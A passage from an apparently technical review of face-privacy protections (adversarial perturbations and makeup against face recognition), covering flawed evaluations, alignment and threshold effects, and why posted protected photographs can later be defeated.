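| EFPP | Learned vectors and a search | About 15 s | No training | No style |
| SIDeR | Two searches | – | Not applicable | A prompt for the new face |
| Flux-Guard | An edit and a search | – | No training | A prompt for the edit |

EFPP would take just over four hours to process a thousand photographs, and CLIP2Protect would take more than eight. DiffAM would take less than 17 minutes, plus the time for fine-tuning. For someone with 20 photographs, EFPP is the more practical choice because it takes five minutes and requires no training set.

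The computation needed to change targets also matters for privacy. Shamshad and colleagues point out that a user's photographs from different websites shouldn't match one another. If DiffAM makes all of Anna's photographs resemble Ben, software may still group them, even without knowing her name. A per-photograph search could use a different target each time with no extra computation.

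## Remeasuring face protection under realistic conditions

The success rates of AMT-GAN, DiffAM and similar systems depend on how researchers prepare a photograph before a face recognition model processes it, and on the similarity threshold at which they declare a match. In November 2026, Parlayıcı and colleagues reported errors in both. They examined, mostly by reading released code, how developers had tested thirteen face-protection methods from 2021 to 2026. They then rescored several attacks under conditions closer to those of a working system.

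### Face alignment

A face recognition model takes a small image of fixed size, often 112 by 112 pixels. A deployed system normally produces this image by face alignment. A detector finds the face and five landmarks on it: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Software then rotates, scales and shifts the photograph so that the landmarks fall as close as possible to fixed positions in a template, and crops the result. If $\ell_i$ is a landmark in the photograph and $q_i$ is its position in the template, the software chooses the scale $s$, rotation $R$ and shift $t$ that minimise

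$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \| s R\, \ell_i + t - q_i \|^2.$$

Of the thirteen methods, only TIP-IM included this step in its tests. Seven, including DiffAM, shrank the whole photograph to the model's input size. AMT-GAN, CLIP2Protect, EFPP and Protego (a newer system described below) cropped the box that a detector draws around the face, but didn't fit the face to a template. The remaining paper doesn't document its procedure. Three teams released no test script, so the evidence for their methods is weaker.

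The size of the face that the model receives depends on whether software aligns the face or shrinks the whole photograph. Parlayıcı and colleagues worked mainly with FFHQ, a collection of portraits, at 256 by 256 pixels. Alignment enlarges a region about 199 pixels wide to fill the model's input, so the face is 1.28 times as large as it is after shrinking.

### How much protection alignment removes

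They first tested dodging on 1,000 FFHQ photographs, comparing each altered photograph with its original. They altered the photographs once and scored the same files both ways, with a separate threshold for each.

The table gives dodging success rates in percent for two attacks. The researchers who ran the tests developed one of them, SSM-Attack, so they have an interest in how it compares with others. SSM-Attack gives each pixel a different perturbation budget and concentrates the changes on the face. The other attack, MI-FGSM, is the plain momentum method, with a budget of 16/255. The first row averages results on the four models from the AMT-GAN experiments, each held out in turn. The other three models are newer, and neither attack had trained against them.

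| Tested on | MI-FGSM, whole photograph | MI-FGSM, aligned | SSM-Attack, whole photograph | SSM-Attack, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 54.8 | 24.4 | 92.9 | 86.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 31.1 | 0.6 | 69.0 | 25.8 |
| MobileFaceNet | 58.9 | 5.9 | 91.3 | 73.1 |
| ResNet-100 | 32.6 | 0.7 | 66.2 | 20.5 |

After alignment, MI-FGSM loses 56% of its measured protection on the older models and at least 90% on the newer ones. SSM-Attack loses 7% on the older models. The result doesn't depend on the team's own alignment code, because a similar MI-FGSM attack still lost 38 to 55 points on the newer models when they switched to the detector and alignment in InsightFace, a widely used face recognition library.

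The 56% figure for MI-FGSM, however, depends on the surrogates' input format and the budget. Remaking the attack with the input format that each surrogate's developers recommend lowered the figure to 36%. In a separate test on 300 photographs, alignment weakened MI-FGSM by 2.7 points at a budget of 8, 22.2 points at 16 and 5.2 points at 32. The attack hardly worked at the smallest budget even without alignment, and at the largest it was strong enough to succeed with or without it.

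Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also compared the similarities directly:

$$\Delta\cos = \cos_{\text{whole}} - \cos_{\text{aligned}}.$$

If a protected photograph has a similarity of 0.20 to its original when the software shrinks the whole picture and 0.24 after alignment, the difference is −0.04. A negative difference means that the whole-photograph test overstated the protection. Across the same range of budgets, the average difference stayed between −0.028 and −0.037. This measure uses no threshold, so the alignment problem remains even if someone rejects the team's new thresholds. For MobileFace, the similarity usually moved the other way, and the team can only partly explain why.

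### Why resizing matters

Alignment weakened the protection mainly by changing how the software resized the face. When the team added the steps of alignment one at a time, cropping, which removes part of the perturbation, lowered MI-FGSM's score by 4.7 points, the change in resizing lowered it by 26.6, and rotation lowered it by 1.5. The perturbation also slightly disrupted the landmark detector, which raised the score by 1.8 points.

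Resizing computes new pixel values from selected positions in the old image, so an attack optimised for one set of positions can fail on another. Suppose a perturbation changes a row of pixels by +16, −16, +16, −16 and so on. Software that reads every second pixel gets +16 each time if it starts with the first pixel and −16 if it starts with the second. If it reads halfway between neighbouring pixels, the changes cancel out.

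Another test supports this explanation. Shifting the positions by half a pixel of the small image, with the same scale and crop, cut MI-FGSM's success on IR152 from 66.0% to 10.5%. SSM-Attack, whose pattern is coarser, lost at most 3.5 points on any of the four older models. AMT-GAN and DiffAM lost 2.0 and 1.2 points in a similar impersonation test, probably because makeup consists mostly of smooth changes in color.

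The same effect can make an attack seem to transfer better than it does. Three of the older models take 112-pixel images, while FaceNet takes 160-pixel ones. When the team made FaceNet read whole photographs at the same positions as the other three, MI-FGSM lost 28.5 points from alignment instead of 9.5. Some of the apparent transfer between face models therefore comes from resizing images the same way, rather than from shared weaknesses in the networks.

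### The inherited thresholds

Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four thresholds, which are supposed to give a false-accept rate of 1%. The earliest copy that Parlayıcı and colleagues could date is in the Adv-Makeup code from July 2021. The code of seven later methods contains the same values to six decimal places. None of the papers explains where the values came from.

To calibrate a threshold for a 1% false-accept rate, researchers compare many pairs of different people and choose the similarity that only 1% of the pairs exceed. The team did this with 500 unaltered FFHQ photographs, which form 124,750 pairs. They calibrated each model separately for whole and aligned photographs:

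| Model | Inherited threshold | Calibrated, whole photograph | Calibrated, aligned | False accepts at inherited threshold, whole | False accepts at inherited threshold, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.202 | 0.179 | 2.32% | 1.41% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.311 | 0.271 | 3.67% | 1.82% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.483 | 0.467 | 2.38% | 2.04% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.402 | 0.288 | 5.36% | 0.79% |

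The inherited thresholds suit aligned faces fairly well but are too low for whole photographs. Photographs of different people often have similar backgrounds and framing, which makes their embeddings more alike when the model processes the whole image. A calibration on CelebA-HQ, where labels confirm that every pair shows two different people, gave the same pattern.

Suppose MobileFace, which takes the whole photograph as input, gives an altered photograph of Anna a similarity of 0.35 to a photograph of Ben. The impersonation succeeds at the inherited threshold of 0.302 but fails at the calibrated threshold of 0.402. If 0.35 is instead the similarity to another photograph of Anna, dodging fails at 0.302 and succeeds at 0.402.

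The inherited thresholds therefore make impersonation rates too high and dodging rates too low in whole-photograph tests. They also understate the loss caused by alignment, which for MI-FGSM was 19.3 points at the inherited thresholds and 30.5 points at the calibrated ones.

Using the same thresholds doesn't make results from different papers comparable either. Two later papers report AMT-GAN's success rate on CelebA-HQ at these thresholds, but one gives 77.0% against IRSE50 and the other 53.3%.

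### AMT-GAN and DiffAM rescored

Parlayıcı and colleagues also tested the released versions of AMT-GAN and DiffAM on impersonation, the task the original papers report. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Method | Whole photograph, inherited thresholds | Whole photograph, calibrated | Aligned, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMT-GAN | 30.2 | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| DiffAM | 31.6 | 14.7 | about 23 |

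Correcting the threshold alone, without alignment, cuts both success rates by more than half. At the calibrated thresholds, alignment has no clear effect on AMT-GAN, whose 1.3-point drop is well within the margin of error. DiffAM does about 8 points better after alignment, almost entirely because of MobileFace. Alignment therefore doesn't lower these two makeup methods' success at impersonation the way it lowers MI-FGSM's success at dodging.

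These figures don't directly correct the published ones. The AMT-GAN paper reports averages of about 45% and 61% on its two datasets, while the reproduction got 30.2% even with the old thresholds. The gap is larger for DiffAM, which got 31.6% in the reproduction against a published 75.79%.

The team looked for the cause of the DiffAM gap but didn't find it. DiffAM's own scoring code gave nearly the same result as the team's on the same pictures, so the difference must arise when the software generates the photographs. The published result averages five makeup references, while the released code uses one by default. In a test on one target, using all five raised success from 33.8% to 40.0%, which closes only 15% of the gap. But the choice of reference matters a lot for individual models. Changing it moved the success rate on IRSE50 from 49% to 81%.

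The Flux-Guard paper reports 75.9% for DiffAM on the same dataset, so Parlayıcı and colleagues may have run the code incorrectly. They kept the released settings and checked that training had finished, but we can't tell from a failed reproduction which number is right.

### TIP-IM did better than it seemed

TIP-IM optimises its perturbation on the aligned face and pastes the result back into the photograph. If perturbations depend on the resizing they were made for, TIP-IM should do worse when a test shrinks the whole photograph. The team recorded this prediction before running the experiment, and the results matched it. TIP-IM dodged recognition 17.8% of the time on whole photographs and 42.9% on aligned faces.

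When tested on whole photographs, TIP-IM came last among four attacks, 42 points behind the next lowest. After alignment, it scored within the range of the other three. Testing on whole photographs can therefore change which attack looks best, as well as exaggerate how well attacks work.

This casts some doubt on the original AMT-GAN paper's comparison with TIP-IM, in which the two methods had almost the same average score on CelebA-HQ. Those tests didn't align faces either, so they may have understated TIP-IM's performance. But they measured impersonation, and the new TIP-IM result is for dodging, so it doesn't show how aligning faces would change the ranking.

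### Optimising through alignment

The proposed remedy is to include alignment when making the perturbation. Instead of giving the surrogate a shrunken copy of the whole photograph, the attack gives it the aligned face $A(x + \delta)$. Rotation, scaling and cropping are all differentiable, so the gradient can flow back through them to the original pixels. Each step works as follows:

1. Software takes the five landmarks and moves each by a small random amount, typically one or two pixels, because different detectors place them slightly differently.
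2. With a probability of one half, it aligns the face. Otherwise it shrinks the whole photograph, so that the perturbation also works on systems that don't align.
3. The attack computes the gradient and changes the pixels as usual.

The table shows how often, in percent, the attacks dodged recognition on aligned faces before and after this change. The commercial services do their own face detection and alignment.

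| Tested on | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with remedy | SSM-Attack | SSM-Attack with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 24.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 98.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.6 | 38.6 | 25.8 | 81.6 |
| MobileFaceNet | 5.9 | 62.2 | 73.1 | 97.5 |
| ResNet-100 | 0.7 | 42.0 | 20.5 | 78.4 |
| Face++ | 13.1 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 88.9 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 8.0 | 54.0 | 18.0 | 74.0 |

The gains are large everywhere except where SSM-Attack was already close to 100%. The commercial tests used only about 100 photographs each. The Amazon result also depends on the match threshold, because the service gave pairs of different people such low scores that no single setting corresponds to a false-accept rate of 1%. The figures in the table use the threshold that Amazon documents.

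The commercial tests also support aligning faces in the laboratory. On Face++, MI-FGSM scored 13.1% and SSM-Attack scored 61.6%. Laboratory tests on the same photographs had given 13% and 72% when the faces were aligned, compared with 72% and 100% when whole photographs were used.

LowKey, a protection tool from 2021, already optimised through alignment. Only part of the gain comes from alignment itself. For SSM-Attack on the older models, randomly rescaling the image during optimisation achieved about half of the improvement.

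The team applied the remedy only to attacks that optimise each photograph separately. A generator such as AMT-GAN could also use it, by aligning each generated face before passing it to the surrogate models. The comparison included no makeup generator retrained this way, so the benefit for such generators is unknown.

### When detectors crop the face differently

An attacker also can't be sure which face detector a system uses. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) isolated the detector's effect by using the same recognition model, ArcFace, for the attack and the test, and changing only the detector. It compared seven detectors on 3,000 CelebA-HQ photographs of 300 people.

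When the same detector cropped the faces for both the attack and the recognition system, all three per-image attacks dodged recognition at least 99% of the time. When the detectors differed, the lowest success rate was 22%, for LowKey perturbations made for MediaPipe crops and tested on OpenCV crops. The same perturbations worked 99% of the time on Dlib crops. TIP-IM, which randomly rotates and shifts the image during optimisation, never fell below 51%. The method of computing new pixel values during resizing made little difference.

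Even rerunning the same detector on the altered photograph can weaken an attack, because the perturbation slightly moves the box the detector draws. With LowKey, this raised the photograph's similarity to the original from −0.58 to −0.30.

Croft and colleagues then optimised each perturbation over several crops and resizing methods at once. This raised LowKey's success on OpenCV crops from 66% to 90% when LowKey started from the MTCNN detector. The training crops came from the same software library as the test detectors, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on an unfamiliar detector.

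They used photographs that were already aligned and did not study alignment itself. Fitting landmarks to a template removes much of the difference between detectors. When Parlayıcı and colleagues replaced the MTCNN detector with RetinaFace in their aligned tests, MI-FGSM's success hardly changed, going from 24.4% to 25.2%. The choice of detector therefore probably matters most in systems that only crop the face.

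### A match with Ben can still be a match with Anna

Altered photographs often still match their owner, as Lyu and colleagues found with AMT-GAN. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) reports that this is true of most photographs that successfully impersonate someone else on an unseen model.

The geometry of embeddings makes this easy to see. Suppose Anna's embedding $a$ and Ben's embedding $b$ have length 1 and a similarity of 0. An attack that turns Anna's embedding towards Ben's by an angle $\theta$ produces

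$$\cos\theta\; a + \sin\theta\; b,$$

which has a similarity of $\sin\theta$ to Ben and $\cos\theta$ to Anna. If the threshold is 0.3, a turn of about 18 degrees is enough to match Ben, and the similarity to Anna is still 0.95. To stop matching Anna by moving only towards Ben, the attack would have to turn the embedding by almost 73 degrees.

An attack can add a dodging loss to its impersonation loss, as TIP-IM and CLIP2Protect do. But the 2024 paper reports that the two losses conflict during optimisation, so an attack that simply sums them performs poorly.

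### Protected photographs that match each other

Face search engines such as PimEyes compare a photograph with a large database of pictures from the web. Tests of face protection usually assume that either the search photograph or the pictures in the database are protected, but not both. If someone downloads a protected photograph of Anna and searches for more like it, the search photograph and the pictures of her in the database may both be protected. *Protego* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that existing protections work badly in this case, because they move the embeddings of all of a person's photographs to roughly the same place.

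Recall is the share of a person's photographs that a search finds among its closest matches. If the database contains 40 photographs of Anna and 10 of the 40 closest matches are hers, recall is 25%. Without protection, recall averaged 71.68% for 20 celebrities in a database of about 41,000 photographs. With Protego, it fell to at most 1.05% when only one side of the comparison was protected, and to 18.09% when both were. Protego reduced recall 2.7 times as much as OPOM and 3.5 times as much as Chameleon, two earlier methods.

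Protego learns one pattern for each person, stores it on a flat map of the face, and bends it to fit the pose and expression in each new photograph. This takes about 0.09 seconds. Its loss lowers the similarity between protected and unprotected photographs, and a second term pushes the protected ones apart:

$$-\log \det G, \qquad G_{ij} = F(x'_i) \cdot F(x'_j),$$

where $F(x'_i)$ is the embedding of the $i$-th protected photograph. For two photographs whose embeddings have length 1 and similarity $c$, the determinant is $1 - c^2$. A similarity of 0.9 gives a loss of 1.66, while a similarity of 0.1 gives only 0.01. When Wang and colleagues removed this term, recall with both sides protected rose to 78.52%, worse than with no protection at all.

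Protego also works against face recognition models it was not trained on. A version trained against three other models cut recall from 98% to 34% on MagFace and from 82% to 20% on FaceNet. However, the faces in these tests were cropped but not aligned, so it is unclear how well Protego would work against a system that aligns them.

Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, also make one reusable mask per person, using only a single photograph. They report that the closest match was somebody else for 85% to 88% of protected photographs, averaged over six models. They measure success by comparing a protected photograph with ordinary ones, which leaves out the case that Protego addresses.

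### Makeup on real faces

Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) point out in *Face De-Identification* that lenses, sensor noise, color correction and video compression can all weaken a physical disguise such as makeup, and that the wearer can't adjust it for each new viewpoint or change in lighting.

In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, including some from the technology company NEC, tested makeup under these conditions at Ben-Gurion University. They didn't use a generator. For each of 20 volunteers, they computed which parts of the face mattered most to FaceNet and added ordinary makeup there with photo-editing software, repeating this until FaceNet no longer recognised the volunteer in the picture. A makeup artist then copied the design onto the volunteer's face.

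The volunteers walked down a corridor past two cameras connected to a different model, ArcFace. The system detected faces in live video and compared them with a watch list that included the volunteers. The table shows how often the system recognised the volunteer, as an average share of the frames with a detected face.

| Makeup | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.61% | 52.53% | 47.57% |
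| Random | 31.69% | 35.78% | 33.73% |
| Designed to fool FaceNet | 0.90% | 1.53% | 1.22% |

The random makeup was slightly more intense on average than the designed makeup, so wearing more makeup doesn't by itself explain the effect. The effect also transferred to another model through a live camera and face detector, which the digital tests of AMT-GAN and DiffAM don't cover.

The study was small, however. The volunteers were all between 20 and 28 years old, and each walked the corridor only once with each type of makeup. Even without makeup, the system missed them in about half the frames. Guetta and colleagues describe the makeup as inconspicuous but report no test of whether other people noticed it. The experiment shows that makeup can defeat a face recognition system in practice, but it doesn't show that AMT-GAN's or DiffAM's designs would work as well when worn by a person.

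### A posted photograph can't change

Someone who wears makeup to evade a recognition system can redesign it when the system improves, but the perturbation in a photograph is fixed once others have copied it from the web. A company that holds a copy can keep trying new models on it.

Fawkes is a protection tool that alters the photographs people post, so that a face recognition system built from them learns misleading features and fails to recognise new, unaltered pictures of the same person. It had been downloaded more than 500,000 times by April 2021. *Fawkes* (2020) reported 100% protection against Microsoft's Azure face recognition service, but *LowKey* (2021) found that Azure still recognised 74.2% of new photographs of people whose posted pictures had Fawkes protection. When the posted pictures were protected with the LowKey tool instead, Azure recognised 0.1% of the new photographs.

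Different teams ran these tests, perhaps with different photographs and settings, so the results don't prove that a Microsoft update defeated Fawkes. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, suggest another explanation. They found that the original version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on the model it was designed to fool.

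An updated version of Fawkes from April 2021 worked on more models, including one where it caused an error every time. It still failed against MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a face recognition model that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, OpenAI's image and text model. The Fawkes update also failed to protect people whose older photographs used the original version. When half of a person's pictures had the original protection and half had the new one, the model that the new version could otherwise fool every time had an error rate of only 6%.

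A company can overcome Fawkes and LowKey without waiting for better models. Both tools are public, so it can run them on photographs of other people and train its model to give the altered and original versions similar embeddings. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with half of the celebrities in a standard dataset. Before the extra training, the model's error rates on protected users were 55% to 77%. Afterwards, it recognised them as reliably as anyone else. A separate network detected altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, so a company could also discard those and keep only a person's unaltered ones.

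A large search engine could retrain its model on protected faces by applying the protection itself to a labelled public dataset. This weakens one of the arguments for Protego, Wang and colleagues' claim that such retraining would require too much manual labelling.

Some perturbations still work on newer models. In the 2026 tests, SSM-Attack with the alignment remedy was trained only against older models, but it still prevented recognition 78% to 98% of the time on three newer ones. However, those three models hadn't been trained on its perturbations, and each test compared a perturbed photograph only with its own original.

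Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also found that a single unprotected picture online could greatly reduce the protection from Fawkes or LowKey, and many people posted such pictures years before these tools existed. They conclude that people need laws restricting face recognition, because altering photographs can't provide lasting protection.
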